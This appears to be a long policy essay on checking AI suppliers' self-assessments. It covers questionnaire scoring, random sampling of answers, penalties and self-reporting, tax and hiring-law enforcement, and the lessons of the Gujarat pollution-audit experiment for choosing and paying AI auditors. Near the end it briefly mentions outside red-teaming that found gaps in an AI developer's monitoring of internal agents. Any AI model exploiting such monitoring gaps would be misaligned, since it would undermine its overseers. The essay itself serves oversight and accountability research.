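| Scoring rule | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
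| Partial credit, all controls equal | 80%: pass | 80%: pass |
| All-or-nothing, all controls equal | 80%: pass | 0%: fail |
| Partial credit, protecting the model counts for half | 50%: fail | 80%: pass |
| All-or-nothing, protecting the model counts for half | 50%: fail | 0%: fail |

Under the first rule, Supplier A's good staff training and incident plan make up for a gap through which someone could steal the model. Giving the most important control more weight, as the US contractor scale does, reduces this problem, but enough minor controls could still outweigh that control. If the absence of a control is unacceptable, the buyer should make that control a separate condition and leave it out of the average.

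All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when an attacker needs only one gap. Marsh McLennan asked companies three questions about multi-factor authentication, for remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data. A ratio above 1 means that companies answering "yes" had a lower claim rate. The ratios for the individual questions were 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84, so "yes" answers to two of them were associated with higher claim rates. The ratio for answering "yes" to all three was 1.44. Partial credit fits endpoint detection better, because each extra 25 percentage points of coverage was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach, or a fall of about a third from no coverage to full coverage.

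All-or-nothing rules also give suppliers a reason to round up. A supplier with a control on 95% of its systems gets no credit for an honest "no" but full credit for a slightly generous "yes". The buyer can avoid this by asking for the percentage and applying the threshold itself. It can then also rescore old answers if the rule turns out to be poor.

A published pass mark gives suppliers just below it a strong reason to claim one more point. In the Canadian questionnaire, for example, a single mitigation point can lower a system's level. A secret mark would stop suppliers from aiming just above it, but they would still have a reason to exaggerate, and honest suppliers would not know what to improve. Publishing the essential controls and increasing the rewards gradually above that minimum is usually better. An insurer could lower the premium a little for each additional control, so that no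 single answer changes it much.

### Automated scoring of an AI questionnaire

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, runs a public registry where AI suppliers can publish their answers to a questionnaire called the AI-CAIQ. Suppliers describe how their service implements the controls on the Alliance's list, the AI Controls Matrix. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out several levels of assurance. At Level 1, the supplier assesses itself and can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated scoring service, to earn a badge. Level 2 adds certification or attestation by an outside auditor and requires the supplier's questionnaire to pass the automated scoring.

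The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced Valid-AI-ted, which it described as a "quality check" by a language model, for its older cloud questionnaire in June 2025 and extended it to the AI-CAIQ that November. Campus Technology's *New Cloud Security Auditing Tool Utilizes AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reported that suppliers get detailed feedback with their scores. A supplier with a low score could then earn the Valid-AI-ted badge by improving either the control or its written description of the control.

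At launch, the Cloud Security Alliance let members resubmit their cloud questionnaires as often as they liked and let non-members resubmit theirs up to ten times. If a weak set of answers had an independent 10% chance of passing each time, it would have a 69% chance of passing at least once in eleven tries. A buyer should therefore ask how many times a supplier submitted its answers and what it changed between submissions.

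Automated scoring is still useful because software can quickly find blank answers, replies that avoid the question, missing attachments and contradictions between pages. Marino and colleagues also had ten AI models rate the documents that their legal experts had read. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, was more lenient than the median expert on 54% of them and stricter on fewer than 2%. Newer models are probably better, but a buyer who uses one should first test it on answers known to be bad.

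None of the 120 systems existed, which is a larger problem that a better grader would not solve. GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model, had written all the documentation. The experts gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5 for realism, and 43% of their compliance ratings were a 4 or a 5. They judged the text, as they were asked to, and a careful reader of a real supplier's documents is in much the same position.

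Detailed answers used to be at least weak evidence that a control existed, because a supplier without it would have struggled to describe it convincingly. Now that AI can write the description in seconds, suppliers can send equally good descriptions whether or not they have the control, so a good description is little evidence that it exists. *From Declaration to Detection* (2026), a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's own blog, calls self-assessment "a starting point, not a conclusion".

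The hospital should therefore give little credit for how well a supplier writes and look for facts it can check against something outside the form. AI can fabricate a test log too, but the log's dates have to fit the release date, and 500 attempts should show up in the supplier's computing bills. The hospital can also call the engineer who signed the answer, ask them to open the original log, and have them explain an attack that succeeded.

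## How many answers to check, and what a false one should cost

A hospital can call one engineer about one test log, but it can't do that for every answer from every supplier. It has to decide how many answers to check, which ones, and how to penalize a supplier whose answer is false. It has to set the number of checks and the penalty together, because a supplier tempted to exaggerate will consider both the chance of getting caught and the penalty.

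### How many answers to check

Suppose a form has N answers, K of them are false, and the buyer checks n answers chosen at random, never the same one twice. The chance of catching at least one false answer is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all the checked answers happen to be true ones.

Suppose a form has 110 answers, the same number as there are controls on the US defence contractors' list, and 11 of them are false. The buyer checks 20 at random. The first answer has a 99 in 110 chance of being true. If it is true, the second has a 98 in 109 chance, and so on down to 80 in 91 for the twentieth. Multiplying these gives a 9.8% chance that all 20 are true, so the buyer catches at least one false answer about 90% of the time.

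| False answers among 110 | 10 checks | 20 checks | 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 18% | 36% |
| 5 | 38% | 64% | 90% |
| 11 | 67% | 90% | 99.5% |

The length of the form makes little difference. With 1,100 answers, 110 of them false, 20 checks would still catch at least one false answer about 88% of the time. The chance depends mainly on the share of answers that are false. A small sample will usually expose a form that was filled in carelessly or dishonestly, but it will usually miss a single false answer, however important that answer is.

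A sample is also better for deciding whether to trust a form than for correcting it. If 11 of the form's 110 answers are false, checking 20 will find two of them on average and miss nine. A buyer who finds a false answer should therefore check more of the form as well as correct that answer. If all 20 checked answers are true, the buyer can be 95% confident that no more than 13 of the 110 are false. That may be good enough for office software but not for a system that controls medication.

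All these figures are based on the assumption that the checker will recognise a false answer. New York City's experience, described below, shows how wrong that assumption can be.

### Which answers to check

Most checks should go to favourable answers, because they are the most likely to be false. Among those, it makes sense to start with answers about the controls whose absence would do the most damage. If 10 of the 110 answers concern the protection of model weights, the buyer could check all 10 and pick another 10 at random from the remaining 100. The buyer would then catch any false answer about the weights, compared with an 18% chance of catching it in a fully random sample of 20. But the chance of checking each of the other answers would fall from 18% to 10%.

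Some checks should stay random even when the buyer has a good idea where the risks are. Suppliers talk to each other and fill in the same forms year after year. If the buyer always checks the same 20 answers, suppliers will learn to be careful with those and can write what they like in the other 90. The buyer may also be wrong about where the risks are, and would never find out by checking only those 20.

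Random checks are also the only ones that give a fair estimate of the overstatement rate, so the New South Wales audit of selected agencies could not provide one. A small random sample still gives only a rough estimate. If 2 of 20 sampled answers are false, the estimated rate is 10%, but that result is compatible with anything from 2 to 32 false answers among the 110.

The buyer should draw the sample after the supplier has submitted the form, and should not let the supplier suggest which answers to check. Otherwise the supplier can gather evidence for a few controls and present them as typical.

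### How likely detection has to be

A respondent who cares only about money will overstate when the gain (G) is larger than the chance of detection (p) multiplied by the total cost of getting caught (L), or G > p × L. The cost includes fines, legal fees, lost customers and any part of the gain the respondent has to give back.

If a false answer wins a supplier $100,000 in profit and getting caught costs it $200,000, the supplier should expect to lose money by lying only if the chance of getting caught is above one half. In general, that chance must be greater than the gain from lying divided by the loss from getting caught. If the loss is ten times the gain, a chance just above 10% is enough.

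Few checking systems come close to a one-half chance of catching a false answer. Suppose a buyer audits one supplier in four, checks 20 of the 110 answers each time, and recognises a false answer 80% of the time. A supplier with a single false answer has a 3.6% chance of being caught, so the cost of being caught would have to be about 28 times the gain to deter it. A supplier with many false answers is more likely to be caught, which is one reason exaggerating a few answers is more attractive than inventing most of them.

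Audits are expensive and fines are cheap to impose, so a government could save money by auditing very rarely and imposing enormous fines, but this has several drawbacks. A small company cannot pay more than it owns, so beyond a certain point a larger fine does not deter it any further. Courts may also hesitate to ruin a company over one answer, particularly if it might have been a mistake. And a company that would lose everything for one false answer has no reason to avoid giving more. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) covers this last problem, which economists call marginal deterrence.

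The calculation also doesn't help with honest optimism. A manager who sincerely believes that the company's safety testing is thorough doesn't think the answer is false, so p × L looks like zero however large the fine. At most, a heavier penalty persuades the manager to look at the test records before signing. Feedback is more useful. A buyer that checks a sample of answers should tell the people who wrote them what it found, including those who rated themselves correctly, so that they can adjust their answers on the next form.

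### Lighter penalties for those who report themselves

A company that discovers its own false answer will do better to keep quiet if correcting it brings the same penalty as getting caught, because it might not get caught.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how an authority could encourage violators to report themselves without weakening deterrence. Suppose the fine for a false answer is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%, so a company that stays silent faces an expected fine of $100,000. If the authority charges slightly less than that to companies that come forward, they will prefer to report. A company deciding whether to give a false answer still expects to pay about $100,000, so it is deterred about as much as before.

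Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to detect the companies that report themselves. Those companies face less risk because they pay a moderate amount for certain instead of possibly paying a large one.

The size of the discount depends on the chance of detection. If that chance were 1%, the authority could charge only about $10,000 for a voluntary report, and the expected cost of a false answer would be trivial whether or not the company confessed. Leniency can therefore supplement credible checks but not replace them. The discount also has to end once the company learns that a check is coming, because otherwise the company would have no reason to confess before the auditor's letter arrived.

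American rules on financial controls seem to have worked in nearly the opposite way. Rice, Weber and Wu found that companies that disclosed a weakness before correcting their accounts were more likely to face regulatory action than those that had not. The False Claims Act, under which MORSECORP and LOGZONE settled, is closer to Kaplow and Shavell's proposal. It normally allows triple damages, but a court can reduce them to double if the company cooperates fully and reports the violation within 30 days of learning about it, before any legal action has begun and without knowing of an investigation.

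A buyer can write a similar rule into a contract. For example, a supplier that corrects a false answer before the buyer announces a check could get 60 days to install the missing control. If the buyer discovers the false answer instead, the supplier could lose the contract. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, the rule works only for suppliers that know their answer is false.

### What random tax audits found in Denmark

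Tax returns are self-assessments, and governments can check them at a scale no AI regulator has approached. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

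Danish employers and banks report much of people's income, including wages and interest, to the tax authority. People report the rest themselves, such as some earnings from self-employment. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, a working paper, estimated the rate of evasion at 0.3% for income that someone else also reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. The estimates changed somewhat in later versions, but the gap remained large.

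Third parties reported about 95% of income, so the overall rate of evasion was only about 2%. Nearly nine-tenths of that evasion came from the other 5% of income. Evasion was much more common where the tax authority had no second source, which honesty alone would not explain, even if Danes are unusually honest.

Some of the gap could be honest error, because working out a small business's profits is harder than copying a figure from a payslip. Business owners may also differ from other taxpayers. The authority assigned the audits and letters at random, which helps to separate the effect of enforcement from these differences. Both led people to declare more of the income that no one else reported to the authority, and had no detectable effect on income that employers and banks also reported. A letter could have this effect by frightening evaders or by making careless people check their figures,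 so the result doesn't show how much of the underreporting was deliberate.

The Danish results suggest two ways to improve an AI questionnaire. The buyer can make a credible threat of a random check, which can change answers even before any check takes place. Where possible, the buyer should also ask about things that someone else has recorded too.

If a developer rents its computing power and claims to have run 500 attack attempts in August, the buyer can ask the cloud company how much computing it billed to the test account that month. If the developer says an outside group tested the model, the buyer can ask the group which version it received, when, and for how long. An insurer can compare a developer's answer about past incidents with the claims the developer made under earlier policies.

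In such a check, the buyer should get permission in the contract, request the record directly from whoever holds it, and only then compare it with the developer's answer. A bill that the developer forwards is weaker evidence, because the developer could have edited it or left out another account. The method also fails when the record holder is not independent of the developer. Some leading AI developers own the data centres they train in, so the bill and the answer come from the same company.

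Most questions about AI safeguards are more like the 5% of Danish income that only the taxpayer reports than the 95% that others also report. No outside party routinely records who inside a company can copy its model weights, or whether senior staff overruled a safety team. A buyer should concentrate its own checks on questions like these, although the 37% is a share of income and doesn't predict how many of the answers are false.

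### New York City's hiring law

In New York City, employers decide for themselves whether a law on automated hiring tools applies to them, and checks are rare. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

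The audits calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool advances 30% of female applicants and 50% of male applicants, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, but under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and may lead to an investigation.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit. Gerchick et al. (2025) later searched for every public audit up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports in total, and found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

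The evidence cannot show that most employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties because one claims to give the score less weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

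Enforcement depended mainly on complaints. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection uses its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* to ask people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But a rejected applicant seldom knows whether software was involved, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its complaint system worked, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). State auditors tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached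 the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the independence of a company's auditor and the quality of the data. Several may have come from the same company, and nobody has established that all 17 were real. If they were, and they included the department's one finding, the department had caught about 6% of them. It had a formal procedure for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but DLA Piper reports that the department used neither.

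Judging by these figures, an employer with a defective audit had little reason to fear a fine. If real complaints went astray as often as the test calls, and reviewers recognised one violation in 17, about 1.5% of complaints would have led to a finding. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. At that maximum, the expected fine would have been about $8,000 even after someone had complained. An employer that published nothing faced even less risk, because the department had learned of all 32 companies in the review from their published audits.

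The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, which is accurate but not very informative, since it had hardly looked. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the state auditors found it had this power and rarely used it.

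The department may now be changing course. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and it has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, warns companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and advises them to list the hiring tools they use.

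To solve the problem of silent employers, the city would have to sample them as well as do more reviews. It could require every large employer to file a short statement each year on whether it uses software to rank or screen applicants, which vendor supplies the software, and how much weight its output carries. The city could check a random sample of these statements against the vendors' customer lists. An employer that wrongly answered "no" would have made a false statement, which is much easier to penalise than silence.

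### What makes a false answer expensive

The False Claims Act carries some of the heaviest penalties in the United States. A company pays triple damages plus a civil penalty for each false claim. The government doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, because a company is also liable if it deliberately avoided finding out the truth or recklessly disregarded it. A reasonable mistake doesn't create liability, but an executive who signs a questionnaire without asking the engineers anything is at some risk.

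Whether this is enough to deter a company depends on how its gain compares with the penalty. LOGZONE's settlement was smaller than its revenue from the two contracts. But if a tenth of that revenue was profit, the settlement was about seven times the profit, and a 14% chance of detection would have been enough to make a deliberate overstatement unprofitable on average.

The law raises the chance of detection by paying whistleblowers. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and normally receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, as the MORSECORP whistleblower did. Insiders can notice things that an outside auditor would miss, and a company cannot predict which of them will come forward. If five employees know that an answer is false and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 41%, which few audit programmes could match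 at a reasonable price.

But employees can report a false answer only if they have seen it, and the engineers who know a control is missing may never read the form in which the sales team said it existed. A buyer can require the supplier to show the completed form to the staff who run each control and tell them how to contact the buyer. Those staff can also correct honest mistakes before the form goes out.

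California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not pay them. At companies that develop the most advanced models, it covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. These companies may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to certain colleagues. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them every month on what the company has done about their reports. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

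The law fines false or misleading statements at most $1 million per violation. A company counts as a large developer only if its annual revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeds $500 million, so the fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. If a false statement let such a company avoid a delay that would have cost it $10 million, the fine alone would not deter it, even if detection were certain. Deterrence would then depend on other consequences, such as lost customers, resignations and closer attention from regulators.

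Many AI companies never sell to the federal government and are too small for SB 53, but they still have to follow general laws on deceptive advertising and securities fraud. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about how they used AI. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when a test found it was 53% accurate on general text. Workado had to notify customers and stop making claims it could not support, but it paid no fine.

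A September 2024 settlement in Texas is even closer to the hospital example. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain to customers how it calculates such figures.

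These outcomes are mild compared with the False Claims Act cases, and a company that won large contracts with a false accuracy figure might consider them worth accepting. Still, the FTC could compare the claimed 98% accuracy with a test result, but would have struggled to prove that a company's testing was not "responsible".

Insurers can act against false answers without a regulator. If a company gets a policy by misstating something important, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as if it had never existed. The insurer normally returns the premium and pays nothing for the loss. In 2022 Travelers sued to rescind a cyber insurance policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. In an application signed by its chief executive, the company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication to protect its servers. After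 a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company used it only for its firewall. The month after Travelers sued, the two sides agreed to void the policy.

Rescission is an unusually efficient deterrent to overstatement because the insurer investigates only after a claim, when much of the evidence is already available. Suppose a false answer saves a company $10,000 in premiums on a policy that would pay $1 million. If there is a 5% chance of a claim and a 50% chance that investigators then discover the falsehood, the expected loss is $25,000, more than the company saved. The risk of rescission may be one reason companies' answers bore some relation to their later claims in Marsh McLennan's data.

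But the insurer checks only after the damage has happened. Rescission can leave the company unable to compensate its own customers, who had no part in the false answer. Honest applicants can also lose coverage, since some US states allow rescission for an important misstatement even if the applicant believed it. An insurer that wants accurate answers, and not just the right to refuse payment, should check the most important controls before it sells the policy.

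### Whether liability makes companies say less

Companies often object that penalties for false statements will make them publish less. If every sentence in a system card could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would remove the useful ones. A developer that now writes "our filter blocked 97% of harmful requests in testing" might instead write "we take a range of measures to reduce misuse".

New York provides some evidence that fear of liability keeps information private, although the fear there is mainly of liability for true statements. An employer that publishes an impact ratio below 0.8 gives applicants and federal regulators a reason to investigate it for discrimination, and the rules don't protect it from that. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. One employer removed a report with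 two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

The published results fit this pattern. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry said in interviews that many tools, perhaps most, scored below that. Employers with fairer tools may have been more willing to publish, or some of the measurements may have been wrong. The 386 ratios came from only 13 different reports, so they are much weaker evidence than 386 independent results would be. *Null Compliance* points out that lawyers may well advise an employer that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit.

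One reply is that some silence is an improvement. If a company deletes "our testing is industry-leading" because it could not defend the claim in court, its customers lose nothing, since a company with poor testing could have written the same sentence. Customers lose information only when a company withholds a specific fact it believes to be true.

Legislators can reduce that loss by requiring developers to disclose particular facts, so that omitting one is a violation. A developer that must state how many tests it ran, and how many its model failed, cannot give only a general description. SB 53's good-faith exemption also helps, because it spares a developer a fine for a reasonable estimate that later proves wrong.

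The New York problem is harder, because an accurate report there exposes the company to liability for what it reveals. A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that disclose a problem in good faith, would make publication more attractive. If the protection were permanent, though, an employer could publish evidence of discrimination every year and never fix the tool. The city and federal regulators could instead protect an employer for a limited period, such as six months, while it corrects or replaces the tool. Applicants already harmed by the tool would reasonably object if this delayed their compensation, so the protection should cover fines but not applicants' claims.

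Companies could report some facts to a regulator in confidence. This would make them more willing to disclose near misses and weaknesses that an attacker could use, but the public would have to rely on the regulator's willingness to act. For hiring tools, secrecy would also defeat one of the law's purposes, which is to let applicants decide whether they want software to judge them.

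## How to choose, pay and oversee the verifier

Penalties deter false answers only if someone discovers that the answers are false. That job often goes to an outside auditor chosen and paid by the company being audited. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to one who doesn't. The best evidence on how much damage this does, and how to limit it, comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

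### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing a false report.

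*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system was failing anyway. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit. Travel, sampling and laboratory work cost about 26,000 rupees, so auditors lost money on a typical client if they did the job properly, but kept the fee if they invented the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

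The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
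- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. The researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

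Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Their estimates imply the following:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
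| Gap, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, they passed 65% of the readings that were over the limit under the old system and 14% under the new one. The likelihood ratio of a pass therefore rose from about 1.5 to about 7. A pass had been nearly as uninformative as an unsupported "yes" on a questionnaire, and it became fairly strong evidence of compliance.

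Auditors' false readings also tended to fall just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit, so the plants had not simply cleaned up just enough to comply.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the results either.

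More accurate audits also seem to have reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and mainly at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by noting that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report.

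The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group strongly influenced the estimate, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues had reason to think those readings were genuine, since those plants had records of violations.

### Why the separate effects are hard to isolate

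Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, except the accuracy pay, which began for everyone in the second year. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the fee or the back-checks. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

The changes also depend on one another. If plants choose their auditors, back-checks are a weak deterrent because an auditor still gains from a reputation for leniency. If nobody back-checks, a plant can secretly pay an assigned auditor. And randomly assigned auditors will not take measurements if the fee is too low to pay for them.

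The higher fee was probably not enough by itself to make auditors take real measurements. The fee rose by 21,000 rupees, but measuring cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing readings, so an auditor who switched to measuring was about 5,000 rupees worse off on average. The accuracy bonus, worth at most 17,500 rupees per audit, was also smaller than the cost of the work. Auditors probably also feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme because of the back-checks.

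Some evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The other plants' reports showed no such jump. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at once, so something else that changed at the start of the year could have contributed. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a surprise back-check.

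A government that copies only one of these changes should not expect the full result. Back-checks are also likely to be harder in AI than in pollution monitoring, where a second technician can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later, because competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a developer tested a model thoroughly enough. Back-checks will work best on findings that someone else can reproduce, such as a test score under stated settings or the number of accounts that can copy a model's weights.

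There are also few AI audits. If twelve developers each had one audit a year, back-checking 20% of the audits would cover two or three, and most auditors would go years without a check. It would be better to back-check a random sample of findings from every audit.

### Who selects the verifier

A developer that selects its own verifier can find people who understand its systems and whom it trusts with its secrets. It can also start quickly, without waiting for an official to set up a selection process. But it can look for a lenient verifier, and verifiers who want work know this. The developer can hire the firm that asked the fewest questions last time, without requesting a false report.

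Limiting how long a verifier may serve does little to reduce its dependence on the developer, because the developer still chooses the replacement. Gujarat already had a three-year limit for its pollution auditors when they were passing most of the readings that exceeded the pollution standard.

Having a regulator choose the evaluator removes the reward for leniency, particularly if the choice is random. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer organisations have the skills to evaluate AI. A random choice could give a developer an evaluator who lacks the right expertise or works for a competitor. A regulator could instead exclude evaluators with conflicts of interest, draw at random from the rest, and let the developer reject one name if it gives a reason. The developer could not count on getting the more lenient evaluator even if only two candidates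 remained.

If the government chooses the evaluator, officials might favour one for political reasons, or because it won't embarrass a company the government depends on. Publishing a shortlist and choosing from it by public lottery would make this harder.

### Who pays

Having the developer pay the verifier directly is simple and puts the cost on the company that creates the risk, but it also makes the verifier dependent on its client. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed most where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have the most business at stake.

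The dependence may be worse in AI, where a specialist evaluator might have three or four clients. If one developer provides a third of an evaluator's income, losing that client over a disputed finding could force the evaluator to lay off staff. Losing one client would barely affect a large accounting firm, though it might hurt the partner responsible for that client.

A central fund keeps a verifier's fee from depending on what its report says. Developers could pay into the fund according to their revenue or the computing power they use, and an independent body could pay the verifiers. That body would have to estimate what a proper audit costs, which is difficult when audits differ so much. If it set the fee too low, it would recreate the problem in Gujarat, and if it paid a fixed fee without checking the work, verifiers could make more profit by doing less. Someone would also need the power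 to collect the money. Research grants paid for the Gujarat fund, so the experiment did not test how plants would react to a compulsory levy.

Governments, insurers and customers could also pay the verifier. A government can pay without the developer's approval, but its budget may shrink when priorities change. An insurer wants an accurate report, but only about the losses it covers. Customers want accuracy too, but each would prefer that another customer pay for the audit.

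Paying in advance is a partial solution that needs no new institution. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies requiring companies to pay for their ratings upfront. An AI developer that has already paid cannot withhold the fee because it dislikes the findings. But it can still decline to hire the evaluator again, so a multi-year contract that it cannot easily end would give more protection.

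Whoever pays, the cost can decide whether an outside check survives at all, as the Defense Department's suspension of contractor certification showed.

### What the verifier may see and examine

A verifier who can only query a finished model can measure how it behaves, but cannot find out who has access to its weights or whether managers ignored a warning. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose giving auditors secure access to non-public information such as model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. OpenAI gave outside testers deep access in 2026, and they found gaps in its monitoring of its internal AI agents, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

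Deep access carries a security risk, because every additional person who can see a secret might leak it. An attacker who cannot get into a leading AI company might also be able to get into a small evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, at the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise documents that the developer cannot share directly. If the developer supplies the summarising software, the auditor needs a way to test it, for example by having it summarise documents the auditor already knows.

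An auditor who spends months with a developer's engineers may also come to sympathize with them and see its problems as they do. This is a reason to have someone else repeat part of the work, as the colleges did in Gujarat, but not necessarily to restrict the auditor's access.

The timing of access matters too. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run their cleaning equipment that day, while the back-checkers came unannounced. An AI auditor could similarly ask on a Wednesday morning, without notice, for Tuesday's access log. A developer given a month's notice may fix problems only for the month of the audit, or edit the log.

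A developer can also get a favourable report by limiting what the verifier examines. It might ask for an audit of how its chatbot handles dangerous requests and leave out the more capable model that its own staff use. The public would then not learn about the larger risk, even if the auditor did excellent work and reported it accurately.

It makes sense to involve the developer in setting an audit's scope, because it knows where its weaknesses are likely to be and an audit without limits could be slow and expensive. But Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the developer's choices, and to change the scope as problems emerge. They also want audits to cover the whole organisation, including internal use of models, information security and how the developer makes safety decisions.

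A regulator could set a minimum audit scope for every developer and let the auditor add to it. This minimum would make reports comparable and give back-checkers a defined set of findings to recheck. But it would go out of date quickly, so the regulator would have to revise it often.

### Who may publish the findings

Developers have a legitimate interest in reviewing a report before publication, because it may contain a factual error or describe a weakness that an attacker could exploit before the developer fixes it. A developer that fears unrestricted publication will probably also grant less access.

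A developer that can veto publication can release good reports and withhold bad ones, as some New York employers did with their bias audits. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, warns that confidentiality agreements can limit what outside testers tell the public. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

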